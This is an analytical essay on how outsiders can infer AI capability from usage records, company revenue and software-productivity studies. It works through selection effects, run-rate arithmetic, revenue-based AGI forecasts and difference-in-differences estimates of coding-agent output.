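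The 19-hour estimate is especially fragile because success on Claude.ai falls so slowly as tasks get longer. Conversations there involve a 3.1-hour task on average and succeed 67% of the time. If the fitted line passes near that point, it drops by about one percentage point per extra hour. A classifier that overstates success by five points would then make the estimate nearly five hours too long. Chat users can also correct Claude along the way, so the figure measures a person and a model working together, whereas METR's agents work alone.

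### Which tasks people bring

METR gives every model the same tasks, but Claude's users choose what to ask. Appel and colleagues warn that if people avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, the observed success rate will overstate Claude's ability on tasks in general. They add that a better model may not raise the observed rate, because people may give it harder tasks.

An invented occupation with 100 equally common tasks shows both effects:

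| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the model can do | 40 | 60 |
| Of these, tasks people bring | 32 | 54 |
| Tasks people bring that it can't do | 12 | 20 |
| Observed success rate | 32 / 44 = 73% | 54 / 74 = 73% |

The old model can do 40% of the tasks and the new one 60%, yet the records show 73% for both. The number of different tasks people bring rises from 44 to 74, but it would also rise if people became more adventurous with the old model.

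Users' choice of model distorts comparisons in a similar way. In the February 2026 data, paying Claude.ai users chose Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks but only 45% of educational ones. If Opus gets the harder work, its raw success rate will understate its ability relative to Sonnet.

Usage records don't show abilities that nobody uses. A survey in the June 2026 edition gives a rough sense of how much they may miss. Anthropic asked Claude users what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own, and linked about 9,700 sets of answers to usage data. The reported shares were consistently higher than the shares of tasks that Anthropic observes in use for the same occupations. This could mean people leave abilities unused, but the survey reached heavier users than average, and not everyone in an occupation does every task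 listed for it.

People who automated more of their sessions also thought AI could do more of their work. They may have learned this by automating, or they may have automated more because they already believed it.

Differences between countries are a useful check on this approach, since people in different countries use much the same models. In August 2025, Israel's use of Claude was seven times what its working-age population would suggest and Nigeria's was a fifth, a 35-fold difference. Income and the mix of jobs explain much of such variation. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) scored 141 countries by how much of their employment is in work that AI could speed up. Scores ranged from 0.14 for Burundi to 0.37 for Luxembourg, and a difference of 0.10 is associated with a twelvefold difference in Claude use per person. An analyst therefore can't read a rise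 in total usage as a rise in capability without knowing where the added usage came from.

### Delegation and product design

The June edition has the best evidence on how the product affects delegation. A classifier rated how much Claude decided on its own, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Sessions in Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in the chat product and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general work. About a third of the difference arose because people use Claude Code to produce different things, and the rest remained when comparing the same kinds of output.

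The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

Part of the gap could come from Claude Code users picking stronger models, since Opus handled 54% of Claude Code sessions and only 10% of other conversations. But when Anthropic compared only sessions that used Sonnet, Claude Code was still 0.26 points ahead. People who choose Claude Code may also differ in other ways, such as being more comfortable delegating. Still, an outsider who saw average autonomy rise while users moved from chat to Claude Code would be wrong to credit the model with all of the increase.

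### Hours of agent work

The hours that companies report usually don't show how long agents work without interruption, which seems like a more direct measure of capability. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents directed by the company's employees worked six hours for every hour of human work. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports a ratio of 19 to one in Anthropic's research groups. Both ratios use total hours, so six agents that each work for ten minutes count as much as one agent that works for an hour, although only the second case shows that an agent can keep going for an hour.

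Session length is no better a guide to capability. Agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. At that rate, a five-hour session contains about one hour of work, and if the agent stops for input twelve times, it works for an average of about five minutes at a time.

A time horizon is counted in human working time, so even a correctly measured agent run doesn't give one. An agent may finish in minutes what takes a person a day, while a slow agent, or one stuck in a loop, would record a long run. An analyst would need to know what the agent was asked to do and whether it succeeded. The June edition states, plausibly, that Claude can operate autonomously for hours in Claude Code and Cowork, but it gives no success rate.

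### OpenAI's usage reports

OpenAI measures how deeply businesses use its AI by the number of tokens its systems generate per worker. *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* reports that firms at the 95th percentile of usage generate 3.5 times as many tokens per worker as typical firms, up from twice as many in April 2025. The number of messages explains only 36% of the gap, so most of it comes from longer or more complex work per message. The gap is widest for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, where the heaviest users send 16 times as many messages per worker as typical firms.

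OpenAI publishes these figures to show businesses what they could gain from using its products more, but they also illustrate that usage is only loosely related to capability. Typical firms can buy largely the same systems as the heaviest users and still get much less work out of them. When the ratio rose from 2 to 3.5, an outsider could conclude at most that some firms had found more uses for the models.

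The report doesn't include an automation share or a success rate, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's index. Tokens are also an ambiguous unit. OpenAI cautions that they don't directly measure business value, and a model that reasons longer uses more tokens for the same result.

OpenAI's earlier study of ChatGPT conversations is closer to Anthropic's approach, but it sorts them into 332 broad work activities instead of individual tasks. Outsiders can't check either company's classifications against the underlying conversations, which are private.

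### Adoption and ability in nine occupations

*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) pairs an index that outsiders can check with a test of what an agent can do. Its adoption data come from WildChat, a public collection of 3.2 million conversations with ChatGPT models, gathered by offering people free access. Removing duplicates and non-English conversations left 1.67 million, and a language model classified 47% of these as work-related.

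Another program then found the three O\*NET tasks closest in meaning to each work-related chat, and a second language model discarded the poor matches. About 668,000 chats still had at least one matching task.

The results broadly agree with Anthropic's on which occupations use AI, including low use in legal services, but differ on how deeply they use it. Somerstep and colleagues found that only 0.4% of occupations used AI for at least three-quarters of their tasks, compared with about 4% in Anthropic's early data. The samples and thresholds differ, so neither figure is a reliable measure of how much of a job AI can do. Matching chats to tasks is also error-prone. Protective services ranked surprisingly high because O\*NET lists translation among their tasks, and the chats contain a lot of translation.

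To measure ability, Somerstep and colleagues generated almost 5,000 workplace scenarios for nine occupations, covering 130 O\*NET tasks. Unlike GDPval, the test needs no human experts to write or grade the work. The agent, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, had to choose the right software tools and use them in the right order. It made about 60% of the required tool calls correctly. It averaged 4.08 out of 5 for completing the workflow and 3.7 for basing its claims on what the tools returned.

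The researchers compared ability, the share of scenarios that the agent completed with a perfect workflow score, to adoption, the share whose tasks appeared at least four times in the chats. Overall, ability was higher. The agent completed more workflows when a simulated user helped it, but its tool calls were less accurate and it made more unsupported claims.

This fits the idea that usage understates capability, but the size of the gap means little. Many of the chats are with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while Kimi K2.5 is from 2026, so the time between them explains part of the gap. The threshold of four appearances is arbitrary, and a larger collection of chats would raise measured adoption even if nobody used AI more. The measure of ability is probably too generous, because a scenario can get full marks for its workflow despite errors in individual tool calls. Kimi also wrote the scenarios and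 simulated both the tools and the user, which may have made the work easier than it would be in a real office.

### Isolating the effect of the model

To measure how much a new model improves results, a company could randomly assign similar conversations to the old and new models without telling users which one they had. Users then couldn't adjust their requests to the model, and the product would stay the same. If the same classifier graded both models, the difference in success would come from the model. The result would still apply only to the tasks people bring.

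None of the studies described here does this. The March 2026 edition comes closest to a controlled comparison, but it compares users. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap was 3 points within the same narrowly defined tasks, and 4 after Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the purpose and the country. People may get better at using Claude, or those who got poor results may have already left. Either way, a change in who uses the system can shift the success rate by several points even if the model stays the same.

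Wilmers and colleagues followed the same Anthropic employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted AI tools. Part of the analysis compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who didn't. Following the same people controls for fixed differences between them far better than comparing two snapshots of a user base. But the comparison measures the effect of starting to use an agent, and the models were improving during the same period.

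An outsider can run a smaller version of the missing experiment on her own organisation's work. She saves a random sample of real tasks before a new model comes out, runs both models on them with the same tools and instructions, and has someone grade the results without knowing which model produced them. Suppose that she has 200 tasks, and that the new model succeeds on 30 where the old one failed and fails on 10 where the old one succeeded. The improvement is (30 − 10) / 200, or 10 percentage points. Because both models did the same tasks, only those 40 tasks determine the difference, and its standard error is

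√(30 + 10 − (30 − 10)² / 200) / 200 = 0.031

which gives a 95% interval of about 4 to 16 points.

The sample should include tasks that staff never thought to give the old model, or it will miss what the new one has made possible. It should also consist of complete tasks, because a saved conversation can't be replayed fairly once the new model's first answer differs from the old one's.

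## Inferring capability from revenue

Customers have a reason to stop paying for a system that doesn't work, so revenue is some evidence that a system is useful and not merely popular. Forecasters have also used revenue to predict when AI will be able to do most office work. But revenue also depends on prices, chip supply, sales teams and competition, so companies with similar models can have very different sales.

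### Why revenue is hard to fake

A developer can train a model on exercises that resemble a benchmark, but it can't do the same for thousands of businesses that each want different work done and can see whether they got it. In November 2026 Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). This means that customers it already had a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much, after a year in which they could find out what Claude does badly. That would be hard to achieve with a model that only does well on benchmarks.

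Revenue can still be misleading. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. Much of that presumably went on research, but a company with so much outside money can also afford to win sales by charging low prices. Some of Anthropic's revenue comes from developers who use Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that Anthropic's amended filing gave no further detail on the amount. These developers pay because Claude is good, but they may stop once their own models have caught up.

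### Run rates, recognized revenue and leaks

Recognized revenue is what a company earned in a past period under accounting rules. Anthropic's was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) puts Anthropic's run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, about twice its recognized revenue for that year.

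Both figures can be right, because much of the revenue came late in the year. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives $2.5 billion for the first nine months, which leaves about $2.0 billion for the last three, an annual rate of about $8.2 billion. That rate is an average for the quarter, and a growing company's rate should be somewhat higher by the quarter's end.

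OpenAI's run rate adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The projected part is less secure, because a business that pays by the token can cut its use from one week to the next. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from this kind of usage, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

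Leaked figures need the most checking. On 29 September 2026 Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. In November OpenAI told investors that it had ended September with about $50 billion. Its revenue for the whole third quarter, which also leaked in November, was $10 billion, and an analyst can use this to test both numbers:

| | If the run rate was $70 billion | If it was $50 billion |
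|---|---|---|
| Revenue in September | $5.8 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Left for July and August, per month | $2.1 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Average month in the second quarter | $2.2 billion | $2.2 billion |

The higher figure would require sales to dip over the summer and then almost triple in a month. The lower one fits steady growth. (The leak could still be accurate about something else, such as contracts that OpenAI had signed but not begun to bill, or a few unusually busy days.)

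Comparing the two companies requires another correction because they have historically calculated revenue differently (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Futurum Group says Anthropic's use of gross accounting inflates its headline figures. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider that keeps $20. Gross accounting records $100 of revenue, and net accounting records $80. The choice of method can change which company appears to have more revenue, but it doesn't affect growth rates as long as the share of sales made through cloud providers stays the same.

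OpenAI's run rates for 2024 and 2025 come from its chief financial officer, and Anthropic's for September and October 2026 come from its filing, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | about $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | over $20 billion | $9 billion |
| Late May 2026 | no figure | $47 billion |
| End of September 2026 | about $50 billion | $71 billion |
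| End of October 2026 | no figure | $81 billion |
| End of November 2026 | $50 billion | no figure |

Anthropic's filings also allow a quarterly series of recognized revenue:

| Quarter | Revenue | Multiple of the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $1.4 billion | |
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.0 billion | 1.5 |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | 2.3 |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | 2.4 |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | 1.5 |

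The last row shows a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, but growth only returned to its pace of late 2025. The faster growth in the first half of 2026 looks like the exception.

### Three forecasts based on revenue

Most people who infer AI capability from revenue want to know when AI will reach some milestone. They choose a revenue series, guess how much revenue would correspond to the milestone, and extrapolate to estimate when revenue will reach that amount.

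In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) prefers to infer capability from Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia publishes quarterly accounts, and it sells AI chips to AI companies, large technology companies and others, so its sales don't depend on which AI company is winning. His milestone is the full automation of remote work. Labour earns about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of the world's output, which would suggest $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

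If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its average rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years. Erdil thinks it will take longer. He notes that internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but has since doubled at most twice, adjusted for inflation. He also saw signs of a slowdown at Nvidia, whose annualized revenue had risen by a steady $20 billion a quarter since early 2023. At that pace, revenue would take centuries to reach $20 trillion, which he rejects as too pessimistic. He prefers a curve on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. This curve supports his median of 20 years, and he gives a 30% chance of full automation within ten.

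Nvidia's revenue has kept roughly doubling every year, so the straight-line projection has already proved wrong. This removes one of Erdil's two reasons for expecting a slowdown soon, though his forecast of an eventual slowdown could still be right. Nvidia's revenue is also a better measure of what investors expect from AI than of what AI can do, because companies buy chips years before they know what the chips will earn.

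Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses Anthropic's revenue to estimate a much earlier date. That revenue had grown tenfold a year for three years and stood at about $10 billion at the end of 2025. Larsen assumes that the leading AI company will earn between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). He loosely defines AGI as the point where removing the AIs would slow AI research more than removing the humans. If revenue keeps growing tenfold a year, AGI would arrive between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. Larsen is fairly comfortable with the revenue range but doubts that revenue will keep growing that fast.

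So far it nearly has. Anthropic was at $81 billion at the end of October, and two more months of growth at October's rate of 14% would take it past $100 billion in December. But 14% a month is less than fivefold a year, and at that rate revenue would reach the top of Larsen's range around the end of 2029 instead of 2028. If revenue only doubled each year after 2026, it would get there in 2033.

Growth rates also explain most of the disagreement between Erdil and Larsen. At tenfold annual growth, raising the threshold from $10 trillion to Erdil's $20 trillion delays the date by less than four months. Larsen's argument therefore depends mostly on his choice of Anthropic, which he made after the company had become the fastest-growing in the field.

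The AI Futures Project's model, updated in August 2026, uses revenue as one of three ways to forecast the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. The forecasters fit an exponential curve relating the leading model developer's annualized revenue to capability, measured on the Epoch index or as effective compute. They extrapolate the curve and guess what revenue would correspond to the milestone. The other two methods use time horizons and how much AI speeds up programmers. Each forecaster sets their own weights, but they give most weight to the programming speed-up because they have a clearer idea of how large it would have to be at the milestone.

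The three methods gave Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, almost the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement should count for little, because he guessed the key parameters of all three. The group concedes that its members may have subconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their views.

### Converting revenue into index points

According to the AI Futures Project, revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index. An analyst can invert this to turn revenue growth into an implied gain in capability:

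points = 15 · log₁₀(new revenue / old revenue)

In 2025 OpenAI's run rate grew from $6 billion to $20 billion, so the implied gain is 15 · log₁₀(3.33), or about 8 points. Anthropic's grew ninefold, which gives 14. The best score on the index rose by about 12, from 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 to 154.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The same calculation for 2026 uses OpenAI's $50 billion, Anthropic's $81 billion and the 167 that Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra:

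| | Growth in 2025 | Implied points | Growth in 2026, to autumn | Implied points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.3× | 8 | 2.5× | 6 |
| Anthropic | 9× | 14 | 9× | 14 |
| Both together | 4.1× | 9 | 4.5× | 10 |
| Best score on the index | | 12 | | 13 |

Both companies had models at or near the frontier throughout, so the gap between their rows roughly measures how much factors other than capability affect revenue. The gap was more than 6 points in 2025 and 8 in 2026. Together, the two gaps are about as much as the frontier gains in a year. An analyst who knew only one company's revenue could be wrong by several months of progress in either direction after one year, and errors in later years might not cancel this out. Two companies are too few to show how large the errors can get.

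The conversion rate is doubtful too. The AI Futures Project defines it by the leading developer's revenue, and the leader was OpenAI until Anthropic overtook it in 2026. The leader's run rate rose from $6 billion to $81 billion while the index rose by about 25 points, which is 22 points per tenfold increase in revenue. The same calculation gives 13 points for Anthropic alone, 27 for OpenAI alone, and 19 for the two combined. A rate of 15 may fit a longer series better, but since 2024 it is closer to Anthropic's rate than to the leader's.

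The forecasters seem to share this doubt, since they don't extrapolate at the historical rate. Their median estimate of current revenue growth is five- to sevenfold a year. If the index rises by 15 points a year, revenue grows tenfold for every 18 to 21 points, which agrees well with the two companies' combined revenue.

Revenue and the index have both risen steadily over time, so a curve relating them would fit well even if capability had little to do with sales. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its curve leaves out profit margins and the share of computing power that goes to customers, and that revenue may not grow exponentially with the index even if those are held constant. The result also depends on assuming that equal steps on the index represent equal gains in capability.

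### Users, use and price

To see what else could have moved revenue, it helps to split it into three factors:

revenue = users × use per user × price

If revenue rises by half, the growth factors for paying accounts, average price and use per account have to multiply to 1.5. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly that much in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's paying customers rose only slightly, to about 100 million, and OpenAI was cutting prices. Suppose the number of paying accounts of all kinds rose by 3% and the average price fell by 20%. Use per account, the best indicator of capability among the three, would then have risen by a factor of 1.5 / (1.03 × 0.8), or about 1.8, which is faster than revenue. But an outsider has to guess the changes in total paying accounts and average price, because OpenAI doesn't publish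 them.

Different causes should leave different traces in the three factors:

| Cause | Users | Use per user | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better model | up | up | steady or up |
| Wider distribution | up | often down, as casual users join | steady |
| Shortage of chips | held back | held back | up |
| Price cut | up | up | down |
| Stronger rival | down | down | down |

*Distribution.* About 91.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing. OpenAI began showing them advertisements in 2026, and advertising has reached a run rate of $3 billion, or 6% of the total, according to Hindustan Times' account of OpenAI's missed targets. That revenue came from an audience OpenAI already had, without any improvement in the model.

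Anthropic's computing capacity limits how much it can sell. Asianet Newsable reports that in the third quarter the company secured $5 billion of capacity through short-term commitments, which cost much more than multi-year ones. When a company sells everything it can serve, its revenue rises with the number of chips it has and the price it can charge, so a better model may increase revenue only by raising the price.

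Revenue per dollar spent on computing corrects for part of this. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 13 times what it had been a year earlier and its spending on computing and infrastructure was 4.3 times as high, so its revenue per dollar of computing tripled. In 2025 Erdil estimated that the industry's revenue per chip had stayed flat since the launch of ChatGPT, despite much better models, and he wouldn't have been surprised to see it fall by 2030. Better models are one likely reason Anthropic's figure rose instead, but so are cheaper ways of running them and a larger share of computing going to customers rather than research.

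In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two other models in its range. A customer that moves all its work from those models to Terra spends less unless it at least doubles its use. An improvement in efficiency can therefore reduce revenue for a while, even when customers get the same work done.

Anthropic's growth slowed in the same quarter that OpenAI's sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this mostly to the quality of Claude relative to its rivals. He writes that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and that Anthropic's data retention terms held back its Fable model. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer.

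If he is right, revenue tracks a company's lead over its rivals more closely than the ability of its models. Opus 5 could be better than every model Anthropic sold in 2025 and still lose customers to Astra. Adding up several companies' revenue removes most of this effect, which is a good reason to use the conversion table's combined row for questions about the frontier as a whole.

### Objections to arguing from revenue

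Critics often complain that Larsen's argument extrapolates a trend without giving a reason for it to continue. One critic compared it to predicting that a puppy will become a giant because it doubled in size in a few weeks. The reply is that dogs have a known maximum size, but there is no known similar limit for AI, which could in principle do any work that people are paid to do. The lack of a known limit removes one reason to expect growth to stop early, but it doesn't justify expecting tenfold growth.

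An analyst can do better by asking what continued growth would require. Kokotajlo pointed out early in 2026 that if Anthropic's computing power roughly triples in a year, tenfold revenue growth requires it to earn more than three times as much from each unit of computing power. The figures for 2026 show that this is possible once, but repeating it will be harder because Anthropic's margin after serving costs is already high and rivals are cutting prices. Growth at very large companies has also stopped abruptly before. Moderna's sales more than doubled in one quarter of 2021, from a run rate of about $7 billion, then collapsed along with demand for Covid vaccines. Demand for AI doesn't depend on a pandemic, so the comparison shows only that a few quarters of very fast growth don't guarantee more.

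Others object that a company can earn enormous sums without anything like general ability. Walmart, for example, takes in about $700 billion a year. Defenders of the argument reply that Walmart mostly captured existing spending, while AI companies sell something new. This is only partly true, since businesses may pay for AI with money they used to spend on software or staff. A stronger objection is that after another decade of spreading through the economy, AI not much better than today's could earn trillions by handling engineering, medical and legal questions while remaining poor at much else.

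Kokotajlo accepts this and narrows the claim to the next few years. A company that reached $10 trillion by 2029, he argues, wouldn't have had time to rebuild every industry around a limited tool, so it would need AI that can take over people's jobs as they are. This argument is convincing for $10 trillion but much less so for $100 billion, the lower end of Larsen's range, which one company may reach this winter largely from programming tools.

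The strongest objection is that the argument is circular. If only AGI could earn $10 trillion, anyone who predicts that revenue has assumed AGI, and the prediction can't count as evidence for it. A defender can reply that the evidence is the growth so far, which measures how quickly AI is taking on paid work. This seems right, but revenue of $81 billion is evidence only about the systems that earned it. Growth from there to $10 trillion is a forecast, and revenue data can't show whether the required capabilities will arrive on time.

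Only the second objection matters much to someone who wants to know what current systems can do. High revenue shows that a system is worth a lot to somebody, but not how many kinds of work it can do.

### What a sudden rise or stall would show

A sudden rise is good evidence of improvement if it appears in recognized revenue, comes mostly from existing customers, happens without a price increase and doesn't come out of a rival's sales. Anthropic's surge in the first half of 2026 meets most of these conditions. The revenue is in its filing, existing customers were spending far more, and OpenAI's revenue also grew, from about $3.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026. An outsider can't fully rule out a price increase, because average prices for the period aren't available. AI systems very probably became useful for much more paid work in those months,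 especially programming.

The size of the surge is weaker evidence of capability. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 5.7-fold in two quarters, which the AI Futures conversion would turn into a gain of 11 index points, while the frontier usually gains about 7 in that time. Part of the difference may come from Claude Code, a well-liked product. Part may be a threshold effect, where a small gain in capability can produce a large jump in sales because a business gets little from an agent whose work it has to redo and a great deal from one that is slightly more reliable.

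Stalled revenue at one company is weak evidence about capability. OpenAI's run rate was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and people familiar with the matter mostly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) covers the same reports. OpenAI's systems presumably didn't get worse in those months, but the new model gave customers little reason to spend more with the company, while Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October alone.

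OpenAI also ended November nearly 20% below its own outlook for the quarter. Its managers knew the company's models, prices and customers far better than any outsider, yet they misjudged sales a few weeks ahead. An outsider who infers a model's capability from sales should expect larger errors.

A revenue stall across all the leading companies would be more informative than a stall at one, particularly if chips were plentiful and prices were falling. It would suggest that there was no new work the systems on sale could do well enough to be worth buying. A recession or slow adoption could produce the same pattern, so the analyst would also want to see benchmark progress flatten before concluding that capability had stalled. Even then, the conclusion would cover only systems on sale, because customers can't pay for a model that a company keeps to itself.

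## Inferring capability from employment and output

Revenue shows what customers will pay for a system, but not how much more work they finish with it. If AI can do a large part of a job, employers should eventually get more output from the same number of hours. An outsider can look for this increase in company records, payrolls and economic statistics.

### What should change first

A new ability should change how long a task takes before it changes what firms produce, whom they hire or the national statistics.

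| What changes | Rough delay after a capable system goes on sale | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | Days to months | People need access and practice |
| A firm's finished output | Months to two years | Other steps, such as review, take as long as before |
| Hiring | One to several years | Managers wait for evidence, and cut openings before they cut staff |
| Productivity of a whole sector | Several years | Many firms adopt late |
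| National accounts | Up to decades | One sector is a small part of the economy, and the others have to reorganize |

These delays are rough judgements. Studies of software development and payrolls give some support for the first three, and the last two are based on experience with earlier technologies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that heavy spending on computers from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganized work and built new skills. Electricity took even longer to raise productivity in factories.

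The same AI capability can raise or lower employment, depending on demand. Suppose AI lets each programmer produce 50% more. If software gets cheaper and customers want 60% more of it, employers need 1.6 / 1.5 ≈ 1.07 times as many programmers, or about 7% more. If customers want only 20% more, employers need 20% fewer programmers.

A large effect of AI on one industry may be too small to notice in the national accounts. If an industry produces 3% of GDP and AI raises its output by 30% over three years, GDP grows by an extra 0.3 percentage points a year, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary ups and downs.

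### The bottleneck calculation

Even a very large speed-up in one part of a job can have a modest effect on the whole. Suppose a project takes ten hours, and AI makes half of the work ten times faster. That half now takes 30 minutes, but the other half still takes five hours, so the project takes 5.5 hours and the overall speed-up is only 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. In general, if AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster,

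speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s* / *k*)

The speed-up can't exceed 1 / (1 − *s*), however large *k* becomes. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites the same limit from the economist Charles Jones's work on automation and growth.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

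An AI that does half the work ten times as fast and one that does nearly all of it twice as fast both produce a speed-up of about 1.8, so an analyst can't work out what the AI can do from the speed-up alone. She can still calculate the minimum share of the work that AI must help with, which is 1 − 1/*G* for a speed-up of *G*, or about 44% for a speed-up of 1.8.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

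Software is the best place to look for these effects because so much of its output can be counted. Developers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues normally review before merging them into the program. A study by He and colleagues examined a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use.

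The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. But this rise also includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company.

To isolate the effect of AI, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after she started using it. Developers started at different times, so the researchers could subtract the change in output among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. This method, called staggered difference-in-differences, gives the right answer only if adopters' output would otherwise have changed as much as their colleagues' did. Output was flat before adoption, which supports that assumption, but eager developers may also have changed how they worked in the month they started using AI.

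The preferred estimate is that AI multiplied pull requests by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. If pull requests are a fair unit of work and hours stayed the same, AI must have helped with at least 1 − 1/1.46, or 32%, of the work. Developers worked about one extra day a month, so the true bound is slightly lower. The average effect since adoption is less certain, ranging from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method. The two methods designed for staggered adoption give the lowest estimates, and neither estimate is statistically significant at the usual level.

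A public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests. That doesn't seem to have happened, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total number of pull requests. The value of the extra code is less clear. The number of pull requests tripled while the pool of reviewers grew by half, and the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, but the reversal rate would miss defects that take longer to surface.

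The company reached its target only in the tenth month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept growing with use. An evaluator who measured the effect in the first month would have missed most of it, even though the company did almost everything it could to speed adoption. He and his colleagues therefore treat their result as an upper bound for the industry.

### From code to finished software

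Pull requests are still an intermediate product. Demirer and colleagues tracked the output of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, from lines of code to published releases. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because present-day developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately.

People also tend to adopt new tools when they are about to do a lot of work, which could make any tool seem to raise output. Demirer and colleagues checked this with two products that don't use AI. After developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, their activity soon returned to normal. After they adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, it settled 23% above its earlier level. The rise for AI agents that work alongside the developer was 109%, so the timing of adoption probably explains only a small part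 of that rise.

The effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption shrink at nearly every step towards a finished product:

| | Lines of code | Commits (saved changes) | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Agents working alongside the developer | 741% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Agents working alone | 658% | 34% | 72% | 14% | not measured |
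| Sum | about 1,630% | about 180% | about 150% | about 50% | about 30% |

The sums combine different groups of developers, since the autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022. The figure for releases is also the least reliable, because releases rose by 29% among adopters of Claude Code but hardly at all among adopters of OpenAI's Codex.

The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, and the number of new Chrome extensions more than doubled from its 2023 level. But the total use of each month's new products in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, didn't rise in any of the app stores studied. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people don't find them.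 Attention is limited, so even excellent new apps might have mostly taken users from one another.

Their model of software production shows how little releases can reveal about the ability to write code. Each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor *G* and human effort stays the same, the fitted model implies that the next stage grows by

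(0.75 · *G*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

If AI could write code instantly, the first term would vanish and the number of files would grow by a factor of 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59. Applying the formula four more times, for commits, pull requests, projects and releases, reduces the gain to 9%. Starting instead from autocomplete's actual effect on lines of code, 228%, also gives 9%. In this model, you can't tell from release counts whether a tool roughly triples the amount of code or writes unlimited amounts. The model is very simplified, as Demirer and colleagues say, and it ignores that developers would spend some of the saved time on later stages.

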